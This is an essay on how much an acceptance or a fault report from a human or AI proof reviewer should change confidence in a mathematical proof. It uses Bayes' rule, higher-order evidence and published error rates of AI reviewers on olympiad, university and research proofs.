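Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and because judging a step may take intuitions that come from decades of experience. But he thinks a strong argument easily outweighs authority. He would slightly favour the physicist E. T. Jaynes over himself on a question about probability, but he still found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

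### The pilot short of oxygen

Philosophers call evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces it with the example of a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where a lack of oxygen can impair people's reasoning while they feel perfectly clear-headed, and where pilots get this kind of calculation right only half the time. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* retells an example from David Christensen that is closer to mathematics. A student who has just solved a logic puzzle hears that their coffee contained a drug that undetectably damages logical reasoning.

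Defenders of the "right reasons" view think Aisha should stay confident. In 2005 Thomas Kelly argued that when two equally able people disagree about the same evidence, the one who reasoned correctly doesn't have to become less confident, because the disagreement doesn't change what the evidence supports. Kelly later gave disagreement some weight. In 2015 Michael Titelbaum defended the view on more general grounds, arguing that a mistake about what rationality requires is a failure of rationality. If so, evidence about your own fallibility can't make it rational to misjudge what an argument supports.

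The right-reasons view is strongest when the evidence guarantees the conclusion, as the steps of a valid proof do. If Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel, they still entail it after she learns about the oxygen. And if we are rationally required to believe what our evidence entails, telling her to suspend judgment is telling her to break a rule of rationality. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has raised this problem most forcefully, and it applies directly to someone who has correctly followed a valid proof and then hears how often such proofs turn out wrong.

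On the other hand, it would be reckless for Aisha to set off across the Pacific without checking again. She can't answer this worry by saying her calculation came out right, because a pilot whose reasoning had failed would say the same. Many philosophers conclude that she must set the calculation aside when judging how far to trust it, a principle they call Independence.

Hume had made a similar point about mathematics in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), nine years before his essay on miracles. He wrote that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain, but that when we apply them our faculties are "very apt to depart from them, and fall into error". He observed that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof at first, and that the author's confidence grows with each rereading, grows more when friends approve, and is highest once the learned world agrees. Proofs of famous problems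 still win acceptance in much this way.

Hume then took the argument too far. He thought that because our estimate of our own reliability is also fallible, it needed a correction, which needed another, until no confidence was left. But being unsure of an error rate doesn't necessarily raise the expected rate. If a reader's false accept rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the chance that the reader passes a given wrong proof is 10%, the same as for a reader whose rate is known to be 10%, so a single acceptance by either reader is equally strong evidence.

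### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of doubt into a formula for scientific reports about catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. With $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the argument being sound, the full chance is

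$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

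Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error raises a near-zero estimate of risk, because such an estimate can be only slightly too high. This is their reply to the objection that a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the risk. By the same reasoning, allowing for error lowers a probability close to one, such as a reader's report that a proof is certainly correct.

The formula also works for proofs, but it is easy to misapply. Let $X$ now mean that the proof is correct and $A$ that the reviewer's check was sound, meaning it passes only correct proofs. A reviewer whose checks are sound 90% of the time might wrongly use 90% for $P(A)$ and conclude that an accepted proof is at least 90% likely to be correct.

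That is the base rate fallacy again, because $P(A)$ has to be the chance that the check was sound given that the proof was accepted. If unsound checks pass everything and 1 claim in 1,000 is correct, that chance is only about 0.9%. When a claim is very unlikely beforehand, accepting it is evidence that the check was unsound.

### When the prior drops out

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies the prior odds that the proof is correct by the true accept rate divided by the false accept rate.

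Suppose a calculation Aisha makes at that altitude is equally likely to come out as "enough fuel" whether or not there is enough. Then the likelihood ratio is 1, and she should return to what she believed before she calculated. If 95% of pilots on that route set out with enough fuel, her confidence should be 95%, not 50%, because the lack of oxygen removes the support her calculation seemed to give but isn't evidence that the tank is low.

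A reviewer should use the base rate to set their initial confidence in a proof, and higher-order evidence, which is about their own reliability, to decide how far reading the proof should change that confidence. People often confuse the two, mistaking the fact that most such claims fail for a criticism of the reviewer, or the fact that the reviewer sometimes misses errors for evidence against the proof.

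The table shows how likely two reviewers think it is that a proof is correct after they both accept it. One starts from a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the other from 30%, the guess given earlier for specialists working with AI. Both accept 90% of correct proofs.

| False accept rate | Posterior from a prior of 1 in 1,000 | Posterior from a prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 79% |
| 1% | 8% | 97% |
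| 0.1% | 47% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99.97% |
| 0.001% | 98.9% | 99.997% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99.9997% |

At a false accept rate of 10%, the choice of prior almost entirely determines the answer. If better reading lowers the rate to 1%, the gap between the two reviewers widens from 78 percentage points to 89, because the more optimistic one is now nearly certain while the other's estimate has barely risen. They come close to agreeing only when the false accept rate is far below the lower prior.

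The prior therefore drops out when the false accept rate is tiny compared with the lowest prior odds that anyone could reasonably defend. To be 99% sure of an accepted proof after starting at 1 in 1,000, a reviewer needs a false accept rate of about 1 in 110,000. (In odds, the prior never disappears completely. The last row compares about 900 to 1 with 386,000 to 1, but few decisions depend on that difference.)

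Testing could hardly establish a rate that low. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer passes fewer than 1 wrong proof in 110,000, you would have to give it about 330,000 wrong proofs and see it pass none. In the test mentioned earlier, GPT-5 passed 7 of 48. No track record of reading ordinary proofs is long enough to justify ignoring the prior, so only the kind of check a reviewer has done could justify it.

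### What the formula leaves unsettled

The formula treats a verdict as a reading from an instrument with a known error rate, which is right for anyone relying on someone else's verdict, such as the user of an AI reviewer. Kelly and Titelbaum, however, ask what Aisha should believe when the reasoning is her own and happens to be correct.

Standard probability theory doesn't help much here, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Whether the steps of a proof follow from one another is a matter of logic, so an ideal reasoner who saw the manuscript would be certain of the answer and wouldn't need a base rate. Anyone who gives a proof a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid is already allowing for a limited ability to see what follows from what. The right-reasons philosophers think the ideal still sets the standard for rational belief, while their opponents think the standard should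 account for our limits. We can't settle that disagreement with a formula.

Lasonen-Aarnio and some others think Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel and also believe that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Sophie Horowitz objects that Aisha could then do the same on flight after flight, count each of her conclusions as correct, and infer from her perfect record that the altitude had never affected her. Developers would make the same mistake if they measured an AI reviewer's accuracy by asking it to reread the proofs it had passed.

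The right-reasons side has a good reply: higher-order evidence predictably misleads people who have reasoned well. In the first worked example, with 100,000 claims, the reviewer passed 90 correct proofs and 9,990 wrong ones. If it gives each of them a 0.9% chance of being correct, it is badly wrong about the 90, even though it followed a valid argument from start to finish in at least some of those cases. But it was just as convinced by the 9,990 wrong proofs, so it can't apply the principle "be certain when you have reasoned correctly", even if that is a true principle of rationality. Since a reviewer's job is to tell other people how far to trust a proof, it should probably use the formula whichever side is right about Aisha.

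The question of which error rate to use remains. A reviewer that has proved the key lemma again by a different method surely deserves more trust than its average. Independence limits the evidence for that extra trust, since the reviewer can't cite the reasoning in question as evidence that the reasoning was good. A second derivation counts if reviews that include one have been right more often. Feeling sure probably shouldn't count for much, because pilots who are short of oxygen also feel sure while their judgment is impaired.

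### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 a claim appeared for which the base rate did become irrelevant. It concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its current form in 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first one. That would be impossible if two points landed in the same place.

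Alpöge found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, while the World Cup final was on, and announced it in a social media post (Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces the post). The map sends the point $(x, y, z)$ to the point with these coordinates:

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
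&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

A reviewer has two things to check. The first is that the determinant of the map's nine partial derivatives simplifies to the constant −2. The second is that the map sends different points to the same place, and one example is enough. The points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all map to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, which anyone can confirm by hand in a few minutes. Together, these facts refute the conjecture in three dimensions and, by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, in every higher dimension. They don't settle the two-dimensional case.

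Before looking at the formula, a reviewer could reasonably have given this post a very low prior, say one in a million, because the problem had been open for decades and Stephen Smale had put it on his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century. People do make mistakes in algebra, and Ord and colleagues consider one per thousand simple calculations a plausible rate. But a slip in expanding this determinant would almost always leave stray terms behind. To pass a false counterexample, the slip would have to make everything cancel, which is as unlikely as a newspaper misprint happening to match one particular lottery ticket. Software can also do the expansion almost instantly, and people using different programs can compare results.

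If the chance that all this would wrongly confirm a false counterexample is one in a billion (a guess), the posterior odds that it is correct are about 1,000 to 1 from a prior of one in a million and about a million to 1 from a prior of 1 in 1,000. Both are high enough that nobody needs to decide which prior was right. Checking the counterexample took less time than writing a dismissal, so a reviewer would have had no excuse for dismissing it on the grounds that famous conjectures aren't disproved on social media. Several independent mathematicians soon confirmed the result.

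### Five hundred pages

A 500-page proof is a much harder case, as ordinary refereeing shows. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people at mathematics journals, nearly all of them editors, and collected more than 100 referees' reports. Referees typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper, though one needed several months for 53 pages. They rarely read line by line. An expert looks for where the difficulty must lie, reads that part closely, and skips whatever seems plausible. One expert told Greiffenhagen about reading the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully and then simply believing the second.

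This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it limits what an acceptance can show. Suppose a wrong proof has one fatal error, which is equally likely to be on any page. The referee reads 60% of the pages closely and catches 90% of the fatal errors there, but catches only 20% of those on the pages that get a quick look. The false accept rate is then

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 38\%.$$

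Even if this referee passes every correct proof, an acceptance multiplies the odds by only 2.6 and raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 380. Most of the weakness comes from the pages that the referee skimmed. The true figure may be better, because errors probably aren't spread evenly and experts tend to look in the right places. But one editor pointed out to Greiffenhagen that mistakes must be hidden, because the author hasn't seen them, and they are easy to miss in steps that look routine to both author and referee.

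A long proof is also more likely to be wrongly rejected. If the 500 pages contain 10,000 steps and a careful reviewer wrongly objects to one valid step in a thousand, it will raise about ten objections to a perfect proof. The chance that it raises none is about 1 in 22,000. A reviewer that rejected every proof it objected to would therefore reject almost every correct proof of this length.

### A located fault and "I found no error"

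Suppose a reviewer writes that the inequality on page 212 fails when $n = 2$, because it becomes $5 < 4$. This is a located fault, a specific step that the reviewer shows to be wrong. Other people can check it by substituting $n = 2$, without knowing how reliable the reviewer is or reading the other 499 pages. If the fault is real and the argument depends on that step, the proof as written is wrong, whether its prior probability of being correct was 0.1% or 99%.

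The strength of the report "I found no error" depends on how thorough the search was. If a reader would have found the error in half of all wrong proofs, finding none at most doubles the odds that the proof is correct. Nobody else can confirm the report without repeating the search.

Nick Katz listened to Wiles give a lecture course on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and noticed nothing wrong. Later, as a referee, Katz emailed Wiles questions about the manuscript, most of which Wiles could answer easily. One led to a problem that Wiles couldn't resolve, which turned out to be a serious gap that took until 1994 to repair. The weeks of lectures had been weak evidence that the proof was right, even with an excellent and attentive listener, and a single question was enough to show that it was incomplete. But the fault invalidated only that version of the proof. The theorem was true and Wiles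 could save most of the argument, so a reviewer who finds a fault should say what depends on the step and whether a repair looks possible.

Most of what referees report is less definite than either of these. According to Greiffenhagen, they seldom find a plain error and much more often find a gap, a step they can't follow. A gap shows that the author hasn't convinced this reader, which could be the fault of either. One referee wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" Sometimes the doubt never becomes specific. An editor who couldn't get anyone to comment on a paper eventually learned at a party that people in the field doubted the result but hadn't found a mistake. They may well have been right, but the author couldn't respond to their doubts until they identified a step they thought was wrong.

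A reviewer can also report faults that aren't there. Suppose it reports one in 95% of wrong proofs and in 30% of correct ones. A report then multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. A prior of 50% falls to 24%, but a prior of 90% falls only to 74%, so that proof is still probably correct. The base rate therefore matters for an unchecked fault report, just as it does for an acceptance. Number theorists who believed that Heegner's proof had a serious gap relied on an unchecked fault report for more than a decade.

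When a reviewer reports a fault at a specific step, checking the report takes little work. Suppose a second reader looks only at that step, and confirms 98% of real faults and 2% of imaginary ones. If the faults reported in wrong proofs are real, a confirmed report multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by about 0.006, and even the proof with the 90% prior falls to about 5%. A third reader could bring it well below 1%. Reaching the same confidence that a proof is correct would take several independent readings of the whole proof.

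### How human readers behave

Experiments on mathematicians fit this picture fairly well. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether an author's name changes how convincing people find an argument. In their first experiment, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates read three arguments online and rated each from 0% (not persuaded) to 100% (totally persuaded). The arguments were an informal case by Timothy Gowers that the digits of π contain a million sevens in a row, a picture from J. E. Littlewood supporting a fixed-point theorem, and a short formal proof from a textbook. For each argument, about half the readers, chosen at random, saw who had written it.

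Naming Gowers raised the average rating by 8 percentage points. Naming Littlewood raised it by 17 points among the researchers but had no significant effect on the students, many of whom had learned that a picture is never a proof. Naming the textbook did not significantly change either group's ratings, and both groups rated the formal proof's persuasiveness at around 80%.

A textbook is a less impressive source than Gowers, so a second experiment used a harder formal proof by the famous George Pólya. Naming him made no difference to the ratings of 71 American mathematicians either. In a third experiment, 214 mathematicians were told to use only the information in the argument, but the names of Gowers and Littlewood still raised their ratings.

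Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that a name affects only the uncertainty that remains after someone has read the argument. This roughly matches the odds formula, since the prior should matter most when reading the proof provides the least evidence. One participant gave Yudkowsky's reason for trusting a name, that a reputable mathematician would have mentioned any evidence to the contrary. But both formal proofs were short enough to read in one sitting, and neither claimed to solve a famous problem. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos expect names to matter again when a proof is very hard or the reader has little time, but they didn't test this. Referees told Greiffenhagen that they check well-known authors' work less closely, at least in areas where those authors have a good record.

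Mathematicians also disagree about whether short proofs are valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether one purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and their answers differed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call it valid. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, by Inglis and Alcock, describes a smaller study by Keith Weber in which eight mathematicians judged four elementary proofs about numbers. They were unanimous on two proofs, one dissented on the third, and two dissented on the fourth, so 3 of the 32 verdicts (9%) were dissents. If the majority was right each time, these readers made mistakes about as often as the reviewer in the worked example, on proofs that undergraduates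 could read.

That figure may exaggerate the problem. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments. As Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) summarise the results, more than 98% agreed about each of three, accepting two typical proofs and rejecting an argument from examples alone. They disagreed about the two that used unusual methods, with 62% accepting a computer-assisted proof and 39% a visual one. So some of the disagreement in the other studies probably came from different standards rather than missed errors. A reviewer's error rates are only meaningful once people agree on what counts as a proof.

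In the 2013 study, people who had rejected the calculus proof were also more confident than those who had accepted it, as you would expect if they could point to a specific flaw. But when the researchers showed the accepters a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting the proof, most didn't change their minds. They could see the step in question and didn't think it was a flaw. This kind of disagreement is most likely when the complaint is that the author left something out, because people differ about how much a proof may omit. Tardos's function was a stronger objection to Blum's proof because it showed that his theorem contradicted a known result, which no one can excuse as a matter of style.

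## How often do AI reviewers misjudge proofs?

In tests published since November 2025, leading AI models have accepted between 0% and 62% of the wrong proofs they judged and rejected up to 47% of the correct ones. The 0% result comes from only ten proofs. The other false accept rates are thousands of times higher than 1 in 110,000, the rate needed to be 99% sure that an accepted proof is correct when its prior probability of being correct is 1 in 1,000.

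### GPT-5 and 48 wrong proofs

The test in which GPT-5 passed 7 of 48 wrong proofs was a side experiment. Mahdavi and colleagues wanted an automatic grader for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They used GPT-OSS, a much weaker OpenAI model, to produce 24 proofs for each problem, and asked GPT-5 to judge them. Showing GPT-5 a correct solution didn't prevent its mistakes, and neither did taking the majority of five judgments. (The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%.)

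Because none of the 48 proofs was correct, the test can't show how often GPT-5 passes correct ones. If we assume 90%, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is

$$\frac{0.90}{7/48} \approx 6.2.$$

An accepted proof is then 86% likely to be correct if the prior was 1 in 2, 41% if it was 1 in 10, and 0.6% if it was 1 in 1,000.

The false accept rate is very uncertain. If we treat the 48 proofs as separate trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 27%, so the likelihood ratio could be anything from 3.3 to 12. With a prior of 1 in 10, an acceptance would raise the probability that a proof is correct to somewhere between 27% and 58%. Even that range is too narrow, because the proofs address only two problems. If GPT-5 misunderstood a step that many of the proofs shared, it would have made the same mistake each time. All seven false acceptances could have come from one problem, which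 would mean a rate of 29% on that problem and zero on the other. The test shows that GPT-5's false accept rate was not negligible on these two problems, but it is weak evidence of the rate on a third.

### Olympiad proofs with a solution to compare

Grayzel had three cheap open-weight models judge 1,000 olympiad proofs and gave the models a correct solution to each problem. Human experts had passed about 341 of the proofs. Grayzel reports precision and true accept rates, from which we can calculate the false accept rates.

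| Reviewer (August 2026) | True accept rate | False accept rate | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 28% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 18% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 10% | 8.5 |
| At least two of the three accept | 91% | 16% | 5.6 |
| All three accept | 78% | 7% | 11 |

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority raised precision from 74% to 86%, but about one in seven of the proofs that passed unanimously was still wrong by the experts' standard. It also raised the share of correct proofs that the reviewers failed from 9% to 22%. The two rules agreed with the experts about equally often overall, so the choice between them depends on whether it is worse to pass a wrong proof or fail a correct one.

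On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not measurably better than the best of these cheap models. But Grayzel points out that when Naik and colleagues withheld the reference solutions, cheap models trailed the leading ones by about 10% in accuracy. Much of the cheap models' accuracy probably comes from having the reference solution.

Results from October 2026 also show how much a reference solution helps. Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to six olympiad problems and planted errors in them, each meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points out of 7. They compared the models' grades with experts' grades using quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights a four-point difference 16 times as heavily as a one-point difference.

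Two experts grading the same solutions scored 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. With a standard prompt and a vote of 16, Kimi K2.5 gave about 2.2 points too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. These scores can't be used directly in Bayes' rule, because a grade can be off by two points without changing a pass to a fail.

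### University and research mathematics

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports the largest set of error rates for reviewers without a reference solution. Eleven models judged 888 AI-written proofs that people with PhD-level training had already checked. The problems came from university courses, doctoral exams and similar sources. The researchers kept proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts had varied, so these proofs were harder to judge than average.

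GPT-5.5 passed 79% of the correct proofs and 27% of the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more lenient, passing 96% of the correct proofs and 62% of the wrong ones. An acceptance by Claude is therefore weaker evidence that a proof is correct, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 3.0 for GPT-5.5. But a rejection by Claude is stronger evidence that a proof is wrong, because Claude so rarely fails a correct one. Starting from even odds, it lowers the probability that the proof is correct to about 9%, compared with 22% for a rejection by GPT-5.5.

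Kong and colleagues examined 95 correct proofs that GPT-5.5 had failed and found that it had been too strict in 94 cases, for example by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. On the doctoral-level problems in one comparison, it failed 47% of the correct proofs. It failed 73% of wrong proofs, but failed only 55% for a reason that matched the experts', so about a quarter of its justified rejections would have sent the author to fix the wrong thing.

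Models that were better at writing proofs weren't reliably better at judging them. Across the 11 models, the better provers tended to reject more of the wrong proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 on the doctoral-level problems. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.) But the correlation between proving ability and a score that counted correct and wrong proofs equally was only 0.21, because some of the best provers also rejected many correct proofs.

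Tests on research-level proofs are much smaller. In June 2026, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* used 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, whose refereeing was described earlier. GPT-5.4 judged each proof three times. On average, it passed 2.3 of the 10 wrong proofs and failed 2.7 of the 11 correct ones. An agent that had to justify every step in writing passed none of the wrong proofs but failed 3 of the correct ones. This doesn't show that the agent's false accept rate is close to zero, because a reviewer with a rate of 26% would have a 5% chance of catching all ten wrong proofs.

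The correct proofs that the agent rejected relied on conventions it didn't know. One was about positive semi-definite matrices, which by definition can have zeros on the diagonal. The proof divided by diagonal entries, which is valid for the matrices specialists have in mind. An expert would have accepted this step, but a reader outside the field might well have objected too.

These results may also be too favourable because the First Proof problems and discussions of them are public. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find flaws or gaps. The paper's author, Yifeng Sun, suspects that the model had learned from that public material.

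*LemmaBench* (2026) found that when an AI judge accepted a proof of a lemma from recent research, human experts agreed 67% to 83% of the time. If half of all the proofs judged were correct, 75% agreement would mean a likelihood ratio of 3, about the same as for GPT-5.5 on the university proofs.

### Known errors in papers

Finding an error in a full paper is harder than judging a short proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tested GPT-5.4 mini on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. The model read each paper eight times, and an error counted as found if any reading reported it. It found about 60% of the errors, compared with around 90% on competition proofs.

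It also reported several other problems per paper. Some of these may have been real, since authors can only correct errors they know about. *FLAWS* (2025) avoids relying on withdrawn papers for a similar reason, and plants errors in papers instead. This makes it clear what the reviewer should find, but a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one the author overlooked.

Referees' reports are a better standard for judging AI reviewers. On 16 First Proof solutions where the referees agreed, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the 24 errors they identified. About a quarter of the errors it reported matched nothing in the referees' reports. Rewriting each proof as self-contained blocks and checking each block separately raised the share of errors found to 66%, with about as many false alarms.

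Newer models have found errors that careful readers missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audited 50 theorems from that journal and found 7 that were false as printed because an assumption was missing, though most of the missing assumptions were trivial. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran OSVerify, the checker that proposes errors and then validates them, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. It found a mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed them.

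But the main conclusions of all 11 papers held up after revision. A reviewer that failed every paper with a confirmed mistake would have dismissed 11 claims that were essentially right. To avoid this, a reviewer has to judge whether a mistake is fatal, an ability most error-finding tests don't measure.

Some AI reviewers report errors in almost every paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in nearly all the articles from eight journals in various fields, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in over 90% of the articles from six of those journals. Some of those reports may be true, but when a model reports errors in almost every article, its verdict is almost no evidence about any one of them. A purpose-built checker did much better in *To Err Is Human* (2025), where experts confirmed 83% of the 316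 mistakes it reported in published AI papers, though that figure doesn't measure how many mistakes it missed.

### Why benchmark accuracy does not carry over

Measured by accuracy, GPT-5 was already as good as a human grader in 2025. On *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs with human verdicts, GPT-5 was right 89.3% of the time and human graders 90.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5's accuracy was only slightly lower on the 48 wrong olympiad proofs, but every acceptance there was an error because none of those proofs were correct.

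Accuracy depends on the mix of proofs, so the table applies several measured error rates to three priors, assuming that the rates stay the same when the prior changes.

| Reviewer and test | Date | True accept rate | False accept rate | Posterior from 1 in 2 | From 1 in 10 | From 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, two olympiad problems | Nov 2025 | 90% (assumed) | 15% | 86% | 41% | 0.6% |
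| GPT-5.4, First Proof | Jun 2026 | 76% | 23% | 76% | 27% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5, university proofs | Jul 2026 | 79% | 27% | 75% | 25% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, university proofs | Jul 2026 | 96% | 62% | 61% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Three cheap models, unanimous, with reference solution | Aug 2026 | 78% | 7% | 92% | 56% | 1.1% |

The proofs differed too much in difficulty for the table to rank the models. Several models have come out since these tests, and they probably make fewer mistakes. But GPT-5.5 would have to cut its false accept rate on the university proofs more than 300-fold, without rejecting more of the correct ones, before its acceptance of a proof could raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to even odds.

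Nie and colleagues express the same arithmetic as work for human experts. If $p$ is the share of proofs that are correct, the number of accepted proofs an expert must read for each correct one is

$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{false accept rate}}{\text{true accept rate}}.$$

With GPT-5.5's rates, an expert would read an average of about 1.3 accepted proofs to find each correct one when half the proofs are correct, and 339 when 1 in 1,000 is. In the second case, an expert without any reviewer would have to read 1,000. GPT-5.5 would therefore save the expert about two-thirds of the reading, but it would reject a fifth of the correct proofs, and almost everything it accepted would still be wrong.

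A benchmark score can also come partly from base rates hidden in the data. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a deliberately crude rule on the Open Proof Corpus. It called a proof right only if the proof contained a line of three dashes and the problem didn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often failed at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote the most correct proofs often separated sections with dashes. A small classifier that learned from patterns in the text reached 75%. An AI reviewer could learn similar patterns, and its score would then partly reflect which authors and subjects tend to have correct proofs. Those patterns would be useless or misleading on a proof from a different source.

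The prompt also affects how often a model misjudges proofs. On one set of olympiad proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues raised a model's precision from 18% to 58% by changing only the prompt, while its true accept rate fell from almost 100% to 87%. A model's error rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold with another.

The biggest difference from a benchmark is probably that authors can now use the same AI reviewers before they submit. If an author keeps revising a proof until GPT-5.5 accepts it, and the proof is still wrong, it contains a mistake that GPT-5.5 missed at least once and is likely to miss again. A reviewer that runs GPT-5.5 on such submissions will therefore have a much higher false accept rate than the 27% measured on proofs that weren't filtered this way.

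### Why repeated votes are not independent

If four independent reviewers with GPT-5's likelihood ratio of 6.2 all accepted a proof, its probability of being correct would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 59%. Four runs of GPT-5 may not be independent, so four acceptances from them could be weaker evidence.

Majority voting works only if GPT-5's mistakes are random. Suppose each of the 48 wrong proofs had the same 15% chance of passing on each reading. A majority vote of five readings would then have passed only about one of them. Suppose instead that GPT-5 always missed the mistakes in seven of the proofs and always caught those in the other 41. A majority vote would still have passed all seven. Since voting didn't solve the problem, the truth was probably closer to the second case.

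Voting across repeated reviews averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't correct errors caused by missing knowledge, such as accepting a false theorem that a proof cites. In the June 2026 test on First Proof, GPT-5.4 repeatedly passed the same wrong proofs, which presented false claims about unfamiliar topics in a rigorous style.

We can estimate how strongly repeated runs of a reviewer depend on each other from an experiment by Kong and colleagues. Kong and colleagues trained their own reviewer and ran it eight times on each of 94 proofs, accepting a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. A single run passed 81% of correct proofs and 23% of wrong ones. If the runs had been independent, the unanimous rule would have passed 19% of correct proofs and fewer than 1 in 100,000 wrong ones. It actually passed 79% of correct proofs and 15% of wrong ones. Requiring unanimity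 raised the likelihood ratio of an acceptance from about 3.5 to 5.3, far less than it would have with eight independent runs.

Taking more votes on a proof doesn't help much. Nie and colleagues collected up to 64 judgments per proof from a deliberately weak model. As they added judgments, the share of wrong proofs the model could reject without also rejecting too many correct ones levelled off. Ospanov and colleagues found that a vote of 16 improved agreement with experts by only about 5% over a single grade, though their settings already made the model's answers less random.

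Using different models helps more, but their mistakes also overlap. Seven percent of wrong proofs passed all three of Grayzel's cheap models, and a unanimous acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 11. If the models had made independent mistakes, only about 0.5% would have passed and the ratio would have been about 140. Some of the overlap may come from human grading errors, since all three models would appear to be wrong if they accepted a correct proof that the experts had failed by mistake.

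*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, when judging how one sentence relates to another, gave about as much information as two or three independent models. The number could be different for proofs. If it were similar, nine acceptances would be roughly as informative as two independent acceptances by GPT-5, enough to raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 4% or a little more, whereas nine independent acceptances would make the proof almost certainly correct.

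Current models have the same problem. In October 2026, mathematicians working with AI proved the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that 12 rounds of checks on an early draft, using Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error. According to Nie and colleagues, OSVerify then found a mistake that both the AI checks and human readers had missed. If each round had independently had a 20% chance of catching it, all 12 would have missed it only 7% of the time. This is one case that people reported because it was striking, so we can't estimate an error rate from it. But it shows that the best available models can miss a real mistake even after a dozen rounds of checks.

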